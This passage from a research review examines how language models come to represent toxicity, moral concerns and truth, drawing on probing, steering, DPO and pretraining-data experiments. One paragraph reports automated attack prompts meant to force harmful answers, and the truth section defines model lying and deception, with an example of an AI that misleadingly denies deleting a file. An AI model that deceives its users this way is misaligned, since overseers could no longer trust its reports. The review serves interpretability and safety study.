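| With 10% 4chan | Strong | 3.23 | 2.6 | 7.1 |

The 4chan model is more toxic than the C4 model without steering, but much less toxic with weak steering, at almost the same loss. On Toxigen the advantage is large throughout, and the weakly steered 4chan model is less toxic than the strongly steered C4 model.

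The 4chan model's advantage on Real Toxicity Prompts is smaller once the losses are equal. Linear interpolation between the C4 model's results gives an estimate of its toxicity at a given loss. At a loss of 2.65, it would score about 23.8, compared with 20.1 for the 4chan model. At 2.85, it would score about 14.7, compared with 14.3, so the advantage nearly disappears. The two test sets may differ because Li and colleagues trained the probes for the heads on Toxigen texts, and directions learned there may work best on similar prompts.

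The losses are also some evidence against the idea that the toxicity direction has become less entangled. Medium steering raises the C4 model's loss by 0.12 and the 4chan model's by 0.23, and strong steering raises them by 0.28 and 0.61. This doesn't refute the idea, because the same strength setting may move the two models' activations by different amounts. But Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the toy model. For OLMo-1B, they found that probes worked better and steering was easier. Less entanglement would explain both results, but so would a cleaner separation between toxic and harmless text, even if the toxicity direction overlapped with other features as much as before.

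On Toxigen, toxicity after steering fell as the share of 4chan text in the pretraining data rose to 10%. It increased again at higher shares but stayed below the level of the C4 model. Perhaps the benefit to the representation levels off while the model's underlying tendency to write toxic text keeps growing. Li and colleagues call 10% a sweet spot for models and corpora of this size and advise developers to find their own figure by experiment. The location of the minimum is uncertain because the experiment used steps of 5 percentage points and two runs per step.

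Post-training produced a similar curve. After supervised fine-tuning, Toxigen toxicity was 39.3 for the C4 model and reached its lowest value, 37.5, at 15% 4chan, which is hardly a difference. Preference training with DPO had a much larger effect:

| Share of 4chan | Loss after DPO | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.71 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 2.70 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 2.73 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
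| 15% | 2.74 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 2.75 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

After DPO, the model pretrained with 10% toxic text has less than half the C4 model's toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts, and its loss is only 0.02 higher. This is better evidence than the steering results that toxic pretraining text makes toxicity easier to remove. It is weaker evidence about directions, because DPO changes the model's parameters and can reduce toxicity in ways that have little to do with any single direction.

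Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts designed to force a harmful answer. Under strong steering, 46% of the attacks succeeded against the C4 model and 38.5% against the model with 10% 4chan data. The difference is 15 of 200 prompts, which could be due to chance.

### Other explanations for the gain

The models with more 4chan text also trained on more text overall, up to 28% more, which could plausibly account for a gain of 1 point in probe accuracy. Li and colleagues compared checkpoints with equal numbers of tokens, but only on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the scores ranged from 31.2% to 32.8%. Extra text is a poor explanation for the halving in the DPO result, since about 11% more tokens would not normally have such a large effect.

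A harder problem is that 4chan differs from C4 in much more than toxicity. Its posts are short, informal replies, full of slang and often about the same political subjects. A model trained on them may represent informal argument better in general, and so distinguish insults from jokes more easily. The comparison lacks a control model trained on the same amount of polite forum posts.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) used this kind of control when removing text. It studied models trained on a very small corpus in which 3.4% of the sentences were toxic. Removing those sentences made the models less biased and slightly less capable. Removing an equal number of harmless sentences reduced capability as much but bias less, so the drop in bias was partly due to the toxicity of the removed sentences, not just their number. The study measured stereotypes in the models' behaviour, not their activations,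 but its design would suit the 4chan experiment well.

No direct replication of Li and colleagues' experiment seems to have appeared in 2026. The nearest thing to a counterexample is *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), which removed medical text from the pretraining data, often a few words at a time. The largest model trained on the filtered data, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computation.

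Yet a linear probe could still distinguish medical tokens from others almost as well as in an unfiltered model, and the gap was smaller in larger models. The filtered model was also easier to control. After training to refuse medical questions, it refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other requests notably more often. At first glance, this is the opposite of what happened with toxicity.

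Rathi and Radford argue that the two results are compatible. A model that has never seen medical text can recognise it as unfamiliar, which is enough for refusing medical questions. A model can't detect toxicity this way, because most of the words in an insult also occur in harmless text, so it has to judge how they are used. One of their experiments supports this account. When the probe had to separate neurology from infectious disease, both of which the filter had removed, the filtered models did noticeably worse. They could still tell medical text from other text, but were less able to tell medical topics apart. If toxicity works in a similar way, filtering should most impair a model's ability to distinguish kinds of toxicity, which neither group of researchers tested.

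*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) partly supports Li and colleagues. Of the base models it tested, the one trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary sampling. But the other models saw harmful material in rewritten or tagged form, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of raw toxic text.

### Frequency and linear representations of facts

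In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied how often a factual relation, such as the one between a country and its capital, has to appear in the pretraining data before a model represents it linearly. Their evidence is correlational, and none of it concerns ethical concepts.

They tested whether a single linear map can stand in for the model's own processing of a relation:

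o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the activation for the subject, say "France", at a middle layer, and o is the final activation from which the model predicts "Paris". W comes from measuring how small changes in s alter o and averaging the result over eight examples. If the relation is linear, the same W and b should also map the activation for "Japan" to one that predicts "Tokyo". A linear map is a looser structure than a direction for toxicity, since it connects many pairs of activations, while a direction only orders activations from less to more toxic.

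A researcher should also be able to use a good map to edit the model's activations, for example by changing the activation for "Miles Davis" so that the model predicts that he played the guitar instead of the trumpet. The map's causality score is the share of such edits that succeed. Merullo and colleagues treat a score above 0.9 as a sign that the representation is nearly perfectly linear.

For two OLMo models they counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same training sequence, at eight checkpoints between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens. The causality score correlated strongly with this count (r = 0.82). It correlated less with how often the subject appeared (0.66) or the object (0.59), so what counts is mostly seeing the two together. Relations reliably became linear once their pairs had occurred together often enough on average:

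| Model | Parameters | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | About 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | About 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | About 4,000 |

Three models are too few to establish a trend with model size. Some relations became linear below the thresholds, so the thresholds are not strict minimums.

A model can also state a fact correctly without representing it in this form. When given five examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the causality score for that relation was only 44%. Stars and their constellations had appeared together about 21 times on average in the pretraining text.

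The quality of a model's linear maps can also be used to estimate how often a term appeared in its training text. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression to do this on OLMo-7B, then applied it to GPT-J, which has different training data. For objects, 65% of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% for a regression that used only the model's probabilities and accuracy. Individual estimates could be far off. For "Princess Diana", which appears 27,094 times, the regression gave 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

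Still, this study did not test the effect of changing the data. Common facts may differ from rare ones in other ways that could make them easier to represent linearly, such as appearing in more regular sentences. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists as open questions whether the link is causal and whether frequency is the only factor.

Applying the thresholds to toxicity would also require identifying words to count in the pretraining text. Merullo and colleagues left out relations that are not factual for this reason. They note that language models associate pilots with men, but "pilot" does not lead to "man" in the way that "France" leads to "Paris". Toxicity is even harder to count, because a sarcastic insult may contain no word that marks it as an insult.

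The study suggests that, for facts, the total number of appearances in the text matters more than the share of the text. Its thresholds held at every checkpoint, even though a given count is almost 50 times as large a share of the text at 41 billion tokens as at 2 trillion. The 4chan experiment cannot show which matters for toxicity, because the share and the total rose together in Li and colleagues' runs and either could have produced the gain.

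What the result means for larger models depends on whether the total number of toxic tokens matters or their share of the corpus. In the runs with 10% 4chan data, the model saw about 2 billion 4chan tokens, which would be less than 0.04% of the 5.9 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining. If the total matters, almost any large web corpus contains enough toxic text, even after fairly strict filtering. If the share matters, ordinary filtering could leave a model of any size with a less developed representation of toxicity. Training models on the same number of toxic tokens in corpora of different sizes would help show which matters.

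## Moral wrongness and the kinds of moral concern

Readers can often spot toxic text by its vocabulary, but a sentence about a wrong act may contain no unusual words. Nobody labels web pages as accounts of betrayal or cruelty before pretraining, so a base model that represents these concepts must have learned them from the text.

Researchers also have to decide which moral concepts to look for, and psychologists disagree about this. According to Moral Foundations Theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others, moral judgement draws on several innate concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. Care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind people into groups. The main rival is Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray's theory of dyadic morality, in which all moral judgement is based on perceived harm. On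 this view, people who condemn disloyalty do so because they think it hurts someone. A model might need only one moral direction if the harm view also describes how people write, but it should have several if Moral Foundations Theory does.

### Loaded words before context

The most detailed timeline comes from Reblitz-Richardson, who trained probes to separate four kinds of minimal pair at 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, one every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000. The accuracies below are averages over the model's 16 layers.

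| Pairs | Example of the contrast | First step at 0.70 or above | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Word-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | She betrayed / greeted the woman | 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment | Excellent / terrible food | 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Moral context | She lied to protect / to humiliate | 5,000 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Grammar | Handed the finished / finished the report | 6,000 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

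The 36,000 steps cover about 76 billion tokens, so step 1,000 comes after about 2 billion and step 5,000 after about 11 billion. The finished model trained on about 2.2 trillion, so context-dependent wrongness becomes decodable in roughly the first 0.5% of pretraining. Mean accuracy over four random splits of the data first passes 0.70 at step 5,000, but the individual splits pass it at steps 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000. The splits vary too much to show whether moral context becomes decodable before grammar.

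The four rows are also in order of their word-only accuracy. A probe can pass 0.70 from vocabulary alone when it separates "betrayed" from "greeted", but not when it has to detect moral context. The dates therefore depend partly on how easy the test sentences are, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges.

Testing the probe on a context construction left out of its training gives better evidence. At step 0 its accuracy was 0.55, close to chance. It rose to 0.67 by step 2,000, 0.78 by step 5,000 and about 0.82 by step 9,000, then hardly changed. That plateau is close to the finished model's 0.848 and well above the 0.598 for words alone. The finished model's four held-out scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, so its result did not depend on one easy construction. Once accuracy had risen, it was highest in layers 8 to 10, in the middle of the network.

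A probe could still pass this test partly by learning which words are unpleasant. The timing fits that explanation too, because sentiment becomes decodable at step 2,000, the same step at which the transfer score first exceeds the word-only baseline. The timeline does establish that the model has more than a list of loaded words very early in pretraining, with no moral labels.

It is less clear why accuracy on the context pairs levels off at 0.77. A model with a billion parameters may represent moral context imperfectly. The probe may also limit accuracy, because it reads an average of the activations over all the tokens in a sentence, which discards much of the information about word order. Accuracy on grammar levels off at the same value, which fits this second explanation. Running the same test on larger models would help to separate the two.

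The individual moral concerns also appear early. By step 3,000, probes for all six had reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer. The authority probe reached this accuracy first, followed by those for care and fairness, but each test had only 16 sentences, so a difference of one or two answers could produce this order.

Language models generally seem to learn simple patterns before complex ones during pretraining. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2026) tracked features across checkpoints using a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that can match features between versions of a model. Most features began to form around the same point in training, and more complex ones formed later. The paper describes an early phase in which the model learns the statistics of the text and a later phase in which it learns features. Explaining the order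 in OLMo-2 1B therefore doesn't require a mechanism specific to morality.

An older study, *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), probed 360 checkpoints of a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, to test whether its activations separated true from false answers, toxic from harmless statements, stereotyped from fair ones, texts that respected privacy from texts that did not, and ordinary text from text with randomly changed capitals. Accuracy rose early and then fluctuated, and it was highest in the middle layers. Directions from a checkpoint halfway through pretraining could already steer the finished chat model.

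None of those tests concerns moral wrongness as such, and accuracy alone can't show how much of the early rise came from vocabulary. But Qian and colleagues also retrained the model on the text used before the first of the 360 checkpoints, this time saving the model more often. They estimated how much information each layer carried about the input and about the correct label. Both quantities rose at first, which they call fitting. Then information about the input fell while information about the label kept rising, which they call compression. These quantities, known as mutual information, are hard to compute for long vectors, so they used a substitute measure of statistical dependence. If the substitute is good, the model was already discarding irrelevant detail before the first released checkpoint.

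### Stories, bare moral statements and Darwin

Even if ordinary text is enough, some kinds may work better than others. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned three copies of the checkpoint from step 1,000, when the model could partly recognise morally loaded words. The first copy trained on fables and fairy tales by Aesop, the Grimms and Andersen, the second on bare, template-generated moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and the third on Darwin's writing, as a neutral control.

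The probes for loaded words had nearly the same peak accuracy in all three models, at 0.740 in the model trained on stories and 0.750 in the other two. Critical noise, the amount of noise at which a probe stops working, differed more, averaging 7.38 for the stories, 6.94 for Darwin and 5.63 for the bare statements. The model trained on bare statements was also fragile in 10 of its 16 layers, compared with 6 for the stories and 7 for Darwin.

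These figures exaggerate the effect. The original experiment tried only five noise levels, and the model trained on bare statements had smaller activations, so the same noise disturbed it more. The author later replaced the five levels with an exact calculation and corrected for activation size. The bare statements still gave the most fragile result, with a critical noise of 1.37 against 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two texts. But the difference between stories and bare statements shrank from 1.34 to 0.44, with a 95% confidence interval (0.01 to 0.91) that barely excludes zero.

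Reblitz-Richardson attributes the fragility to memorisation. During fine-tuning, the loss fell from 5.5 to 1.0 on the bare statements but only from 4.3 to 4.0 on the stories. The model had evidently learned the templates, so a probe may depend on narrow patterns that a little noise destroys. If so, repetition causes the fragility, and the moral content of the statements may be irrelevant. Equally repetitive neutral statements, such as "Copper is a metal", would test this, but the experiment did not include any.

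The stories did not clearly help either. They gave about the same robustness as Darwin, so there is no sign that their moral content mattered. The experiment was also very small. Each copy trained for 1,000 steps, with two sequences of 1,024 tokens per step. That is about 2 million tokens, roughly as many as the original model processed in a single step of pretraining. These results do not justify putting more fables, or fewer moral rules, into a pretraining corpus.

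### Five moral foundations before and after post-training

OLMo-2 1B is one small model, and its probes were trained and tested on similar sentences. Yu and colleagues used more models and a harder test. For each of the five original foundations, they collected about 200 one-sentence scenes, such as a teenager laughing at a person fumbling with groceries. A language model wrote most of the scenes, and people reviewed them. A matching set described breaches of social convention. The difference between a model's average activations on the two sets gave a direction for each foundation. Yu and colleagues then used these directions to score Reddit posts that people had already labelled by foundation.

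Separation is the average distance the scores of the non-moral posts would have to move to match the distribution of the moral posts' scores, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If the two distributions have the same shape and one is half a standard deviation higher, the separation is 0.5.

All five foundations were separable in all seven base models, with values from 0.16 to 0.71. This supports the claim that ordinary pretraining is enough, but the separation is modest. The median AUROC across the base models was 0.61 for authority, the strongest foundation, and 0.56 for loyalty, the weakest, while guessing would give 0.5. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best layer for each foundation using the same posts they used to calculate the scores. In a third of the layers of the base Llama-3.1-8B, the directions pointed the wrong way, so non-moral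 posts scored higher than moral ones.

Post-training had no uniform effect:

| Model | Change in separation after post-training |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Care rose by 0.35 |
| Mistral-7B | Sanctity rose by 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No foundation changed by more than 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All five fell, by 0.09 to 0.34 |
| Larger Qwen2.5 models and Qwen3-30B | Mostly small decreases |

The evidence is stronger for the increases than for the decreases. Yu and colleagues compared the two versions of each model at the layer where the base model scored highest. A layer chosen for its high score will tend to score lower in any second measurement, so some decrease is likely even if post-training had no effect. This probably doesn't fully explain the decreases, since most of the post-trained Qwen2.5 models also had lower or similar scores at their own best layers.

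Consistency improved most clearly. In the two Llama models, the share of layers with a reversed direction fell from 33% to 4% and from 25% to 3%. So post-training can make an existing moral distinction much more uniform across a model's layers, but no foundation first appeared during post-training. It is unclear from this comparison which part of post-training is responsible, because each finished model has been through several.

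### One moral concept or several

Yu and colleagues interpret the separable directions as support for moral pluralism over the harm view. The inference is weak because posts about loyalty are often about teams, families and countries, while posts about care are often about injury and illness. A model that represented only harm and a text's topic would also have separable directions for loyalty and care. To support pluralism, the directions would have to differ in moral content as well as topic.

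The six moral directions in OLMo-2 1B overlap with one another much more than the directions for matched non-moral concepts do, so moral texts have something in common beyond being different from neutral ones. A supporter of the harm view could say that the shared part is harm.

This suggests a test. Suppose the care direction, which comes from sentences about hurting and neglecting people, simply is the harm direction c, and every other moral direction is a mixture of harm and a private part:

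vᵢ = aᵢ·c + bᵢ·uᵢ

If the parts uᵢ specific to each foundation are at right angles to c and to one another, foundation i overlaps with care by aᵢ, and foundations i and j overlap by aᵢ·aⱼ. Foundations other than care should then overlap much more with care than with one another.

In the cosines that Reblitz-Richardson gives for layer 7, care has the least in common with the other moral foundations, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it is their core. The other five have a mean cosine of 0.23 with care and 0.28 with one another. If care were the only thing they shared, their cosines with one another would average about 0.05. The same pattern appears in the first layer (0.18 and 0.23) and the last (0.21 and 0.29).

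This counts against only the simplest version of the harm view. Schein and Gray's view concerns perceived harm, which can include damage to a community or a soul, and the care sentences may cover only its most obvious forms. The shared part could still be perceived harm, or it could be emotional intensity. Neither study tested this, but researchers could have people rate betrayals and acts of sacrilege for harmfulness and for emotional intensity, then check which rating better predicts a text's score on the shared direction.

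The two studies agree well on which concerns are close together, although they used different models, texts and measures. Yu and colleagues found that loyalty and authority were nearly indistinguishable in all 14 of their models, with separations between 0.06 and 0.27. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14. In OLMo-2 1B, loyalty and authority also overlap more than any other pair at layers 7 and 15, and fairness overlaps more with authority (0.29 at layer 7) than with care (0.26).

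Moral Foundations Theory groups fairness with care, so neither study supports its division into individual and group concerns. Reblitz-Richardson tested the division directly and found no sign of it, but the test could not have reached statistical significance. There are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.10. The consistency across Yu and colleagues' models is better evidence against the division. Surveys of people in different cultures don't reliably produce the two groups either, so their absence in the models is not necessarily a defect.

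The findings on sanctity appear to conflict. Sanctity was far from the other foundations in 12 of Yu and colleagues' models, but a clustering algorithm grouped it with care in 10 of the 16 layers of OLMo-2 1B. Even so, care and sanctity overlap less than the average pair at all three layers with published cosines. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that both concern the protection of something vulnerable, but the algorithm may have grouped them because neither fits well anywhere else, which would be consistent with Yu and colleagues' result.

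Roughly, the representations of care and sanctity are somewhat separate from the others, while those of fairness, loyalty and authority sit closer together in the middle. Yu and colleagues attribute this closeness to pretraining together with post-training that rewards compliance. But loyalty and authority are just as hard to separate in the base models, so ordinary text probably explains most of it. This arrangement falls between the two psychological theories, with more than one kind of moral concern but fewer than five clearly distinct ones.

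The shared part seems to form first. The mean cosine between the six directions, averaged over layers 6 to 15, was 0.06 at step 0. It rose to 0.18 by step 1,000 and 0.34 by step 5,000, then slowly fell to 0.29 by step 36,000. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model forms a general arrangement early and then gradually separates the concerns. The evidence for the early rise is stronger than for the later decline, which is small and comes from a single training run.

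Reblitz-Richardson's attempt to reproduce the geometry with published vignettes adds only a little evidence. It used 30 scenes, five per foundation, and again found positive cosines between all the directions in the 7B version of OLMo-2. But it subtracted the same neutral texts from every foundation, which creates overlap even between unrelated concepts. The stronger evidence is that each new direction overlapped with the original direction for the same foundation by between 0.07 and 0.21, whereas random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would typically overlap by about 0.016. These figures still don't show whether the new care direction resembles the old care direction more than it resembles the old loyalty direction.

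Dilemmas provide another test of whether the separate directions matter when the model processes harder cases. Reblitz-Richardson built directions for 15 kinds of dilemma, such as a nurse who breaks hospital rules to relieve a dying patient's pain, which sets care against authority. On average, 12% of a dilemma direction's squared length lay in the plane spanned by the directions for its two concerns, compared with 4% for planes of unrelated concerns. The model's representation of a dilemma therefore reflects the concerns in conflict. Most of the remaining 88% probably reflects the style of the texts, since the dilemmas are short narratives and the original sentences are plain statements. Some of it may represent the conflict itself, but the experiment can't separate the two.

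### Whether the directions affect moral answers

Yu and colleagues tested whether the models use the direction for each moral foundation by steering them along it while they answered a standard moral questionnaire. The models rated each item from 1 to 5, and a model's score was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability it gave each one. They added or subtracted each direction at up to 20% of the usual length of an activation. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose almost linearly with steering strength.

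The effects were often small. At the maximum steering strength of 0.2, Llama-3.1-8B's score shifted by 0.08 points on a five-point scale before post-training and 0.28 after it (0.41 and 1.42 points per unit of steering). Mistral-7B showed almost no response before post-training and a shift of about half a point after it. The Qwen models became two to four times less responsive after post-training. In each family, post-training moved the effect of steering and the separation of the foundations in broadly the same direction.

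Steering with sparse autoencoder features had a larger effect than steering with the full direction in 17 of 20 cases. In the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, some of the features for care respond to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. But some labels are doubtful. One feature that GPT-5.1 assigned to authority responds to job titles containing "assistant", and one for fairness responds to the grading of medical evidence. No feature received a confident label for loyalty.

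The questionnaire experiment lacks two checks. For each foundation, the researchers chose the layer where steering raised the score most steeply, but they don't report how often the same search succeeds with random directions. They also report only the score for the foundation they steered. If adding the loyalty direction raised the authority score just as much, which the geometry of the directions makes likely, the result would show only that the model uses some moral direction, not the loyalty direction in particular.

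In the 7B version of OLMo-2, Reblitz-Richardson found that removing one moral foundation's direction damaged the model's continuations of text about that foundation more than its continuations of text about the others, at every layer tested. This experiment comes closer to testing whether the model uses each direction, but it too lacks a comparison with random directions, and Reblitz-Richardson treats the result as preliminary.

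Yu and colleagues also tested whether steering changes answers to other questionnaires. They steered the 14 models towards care and away from authority, then measured six scores on a general survey of values, including concern for others' welfare and respect for tradition. The scores moved in the predicted direction in 64 of 84 cases, but the cases are not independent because two of the six scores are averages that include the other four. On a single question about political views, only 4 of the 14 models moved towards the liberal end, as predicted, and several did not move at all. The base version of Mistral-7B moved opposite to the prediction on every measure, even though its activations had separated all five foundations.

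## Truth and honesty

Whether a speaker is honest does not settle whether their statement is true, so it helps to separate four notions: whether a statement is true, what the model takes to be true, whether it says what it takes to be true, and whether it intends to deceive. Researchers usually treat an answer as what the model takes to be true if the model gives it consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards another.

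| Case | Statement is true | Model has the fact right | Says what it takes to be true | Intends to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake: it takes Sydney to be the capital and says so | No | No | Yes | No |
| Lie: it has Canberra right but says Sydney to mislead | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Failed lie: it takes Sydney to be the capital but says Canberra to mislead | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Fiction: it has Canberra right but writes a character who says Sydney | No | Yes | No | No |
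| Misleading truth: it deleted a file yesterday and, when asked, says "I deleted nothing today" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No two of the notions match in every row. For example, the honest mistake is sincere but false, and the misleading truth is sincere but deceptive.

Researchers use "lie" for different rows. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) uses it for any falsehood. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, look for "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes to be false. These include the failed lie but not the misleading truth. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false, and *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) excludes honest mistakes and transparent fiction. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), earlier tests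 of honesty often confused ignorance with deception. Because these definitions differ, a probe that works under one can fail under another.

### Why predicting text rewards a truth signal

The pretraining objective has no term for truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that it still rewards models for tracking truth, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to say that the Earth is flat. A model that tracks whether the text so far is true can better predict what comes next.

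They worked out the size of this benefit using artificial texts of four tokens, x y x′ y′, such as "France Paris Italy Rome". Each subject x has one correct attribute g(x). With probability ρ both attributes in a text are correct, and otherwise both are random.

Suppose a model has memorised every correct attribute and has to predict y′. If it ignores the first pair, the best it can do is to give g(x′) a probability of about ρ and spread the rest evenly. If it first checks whether y matches g(x), it can be nearly certain of g(x′) after a true pair and spread its whole prediction evenly after a false one. With many possible attributes, checking lowers the average loss by

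H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

The check lowers the average loss by 0.69 when half the texts are true, by 0.056 when 99% are, and by zero when all are. For example, with ρ = 0.99 and 512 attributes, the loss on a random attribute is about 10.8 without the check and 6.2 with it. The check lowers the loss by 4.6 on the 1% of texts that are false and by 0.01 on the rest, which averages to 0.056.

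The "correct" attribute here is the one that usually follows a subject in the training text. The signal therefore tracks what the model treats as true. If most of the text repeated a misconception, the model would learn to treat a correction as false.

The argument also depends on false statements clustering in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues checked this in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled each event as certain to have happened, certain not to have happened, or uncertain. About 2.1% of the events labelled as certain either way had not happened, and two events from the same article had both not happened about twice as often as chance would predict. This evidence is indirect because the labelling counts "the minister did not resign" as false even if the sentence is true, so an article that reports several non-events isn't necessarily unreliable.

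### How a one-layer model makes truth linear

Ravfogel and colleagues then studied how a very small model computes the signal. It has one attention layer, which averages over the tokens so far, and a normalisation step, which divides each activation by its length. After training, the layer's matrix W acts on subjects and attributes in opposite ways:

W·e(x) = −α₁·e(x) + β₁·u(g(x))

W·e(y) = α₂·e(g⁻¹(y)) − β₂·u(y)

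Here e(x) is the input vector for token x, u(y) is the output vector that predicts token y, and g⁻¹(y) is the subject that y belongs to. The coefficients are positive, so "France" removes some of the France vector and adds a prediction of Paris, while "Paris" adds some of the France vector and removes the prediction of Paris.

If all four coefficients are 1, the two contributions cancel exactly for "France Paris". For "France Rome", they leave minus France, plus Italy, plus a prediction of Paris, minus a prediction of Rome. Attention halves these four parts and adds them to the activation, which already contains one unit for the current token and one for its position. The squared length is then 2 for the true pair and 2 + 4 × ¼ = 3 for the false one.

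A linear probe can't use this difference in length directly. The activations for "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" add up to the same vector as those for "France Rome" and "Italy Paris". Any linear score therefore gives the two true pairs the same total as the two false ones, so it can't put both true pairs above a threshold and both false pairs below it.

Normalisation solves the problem by dividing each vector by its length. The position component starts at 1 in every case and becomes 1/√2 = 0.71 for true pairs and 1/√3 = 0.58 for false ones, so a threshold of 0.64 on that component separates them. The model is also more confident after a true pair, because dividing by a smaller length leaves larger scores for the next token.

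When training could adjust all the parameters, the model learned in two phases. With 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99, it memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches and predicted them confidently even after a false pair. A linear probe suddenly began to separate true from false only after about 7,500 batches, or a million texts. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident in the memorised attribute after a false pair. Memorisation probably has to come first because the model can't detect a mismatch without a stored fact to compare with.

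A larger share of true text delayed the second phase, but the signal still appeared at ρ = 0.999 and failed to appear only at ρ = 1. When every text is true, the first pair doesn't help the model predict the second, so the model learns to attend only to the current subject. When Ravfogel and colleagues fixed the attention to average over all the tokens, the signal appeared even at ρ = 1.

These experiments varied how much of the text was true, but not how strongly true and false statements cluster. In the artificial texts, if one attribute is false, the next is almost certainly false too. In the news articles, if one event did not happen, the chance that another did not happen rises only from about 2% to about 4%. Tracking truth must help much less when the clustering is this weak, although a long document contains many statements to learn from.

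### Truth signals in pretrained models

Researchers found truth directions in large models before anyone could explain them. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2024), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used simple true and false statements, such as "The city of Kozhikode is in India", and popularised difference in means as a way to find the direction. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they found the linear structure becomes clearer as models grow. But the direction can shift when a statement contains "not", which suggests that the direction reflects wording as well as truth.

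Ravfogel and colleagues tested their account in Llama-3-8B, a model they had not trained. When the model predicted a person's language, the probability it gave the correct answer was less than a quarter as high after false sentences as after true ones, so its predictions depend on whether the preceding text is true. A linear probe separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. Adding the truth direction at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the correct answer even after false sentences.

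They also used public checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B to follow the model through pretraining. Each input had four factual statements, and the probe's task was to classify whether the first three were true.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

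The truth signal clearly forms during pretraining, but the two phases overlap. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because training keeps introducing new facts. They also found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. The results give more support to their explanation of why models learn a truth signal than to their explanation of how models learn it.

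In a separate test, the researchers trained small transformers on natural sentences, always grouping true sentences with other true ones. The same two phases appeared, but each model learned only one type of fact, such as where people work. This does not explain why a single direction often separates true statements from false ones across many subjects.

### The truth direction survives post-training

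Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared truth directions in three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning only, and the finished Instruct model. They computed each direction as a difference in means on five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. They describe the cosines between the three models' directions as high, but show them only as colours in a heat map.

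The transfer results are more precise. If post-training had changed the direction much, a frozen probe from the base model should work poorly on the Instruct model. They also tried steering the Instruct model with each direction to flip its judgement of a statement between "TRUE" and "FALSE". For false statements, the intervention effect is

(P′ − P) / (1 − P)

where P is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" before steering, and P′ is the same difference afterwards. If steering raises the difference from −0.8 to 0.64, the effect is 1.44/1.8 = 0.8. An effect of 1 is a complete flip.

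| Test statements | Accuracy, Instruct probe | Accuracy, base probe | Effect, Instruct direction | Effect, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Element symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

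On average, the base model's truth direction does slightly better than the Instruct model's own. The results for Mistral-7B are similar, with effects differing by at most 0.02. This is good evidence that the truth direction comes from pretraining and that ordinary post-training leaves it largely intact. Du and colleagues found that the refusal direction, by contrast, does change.

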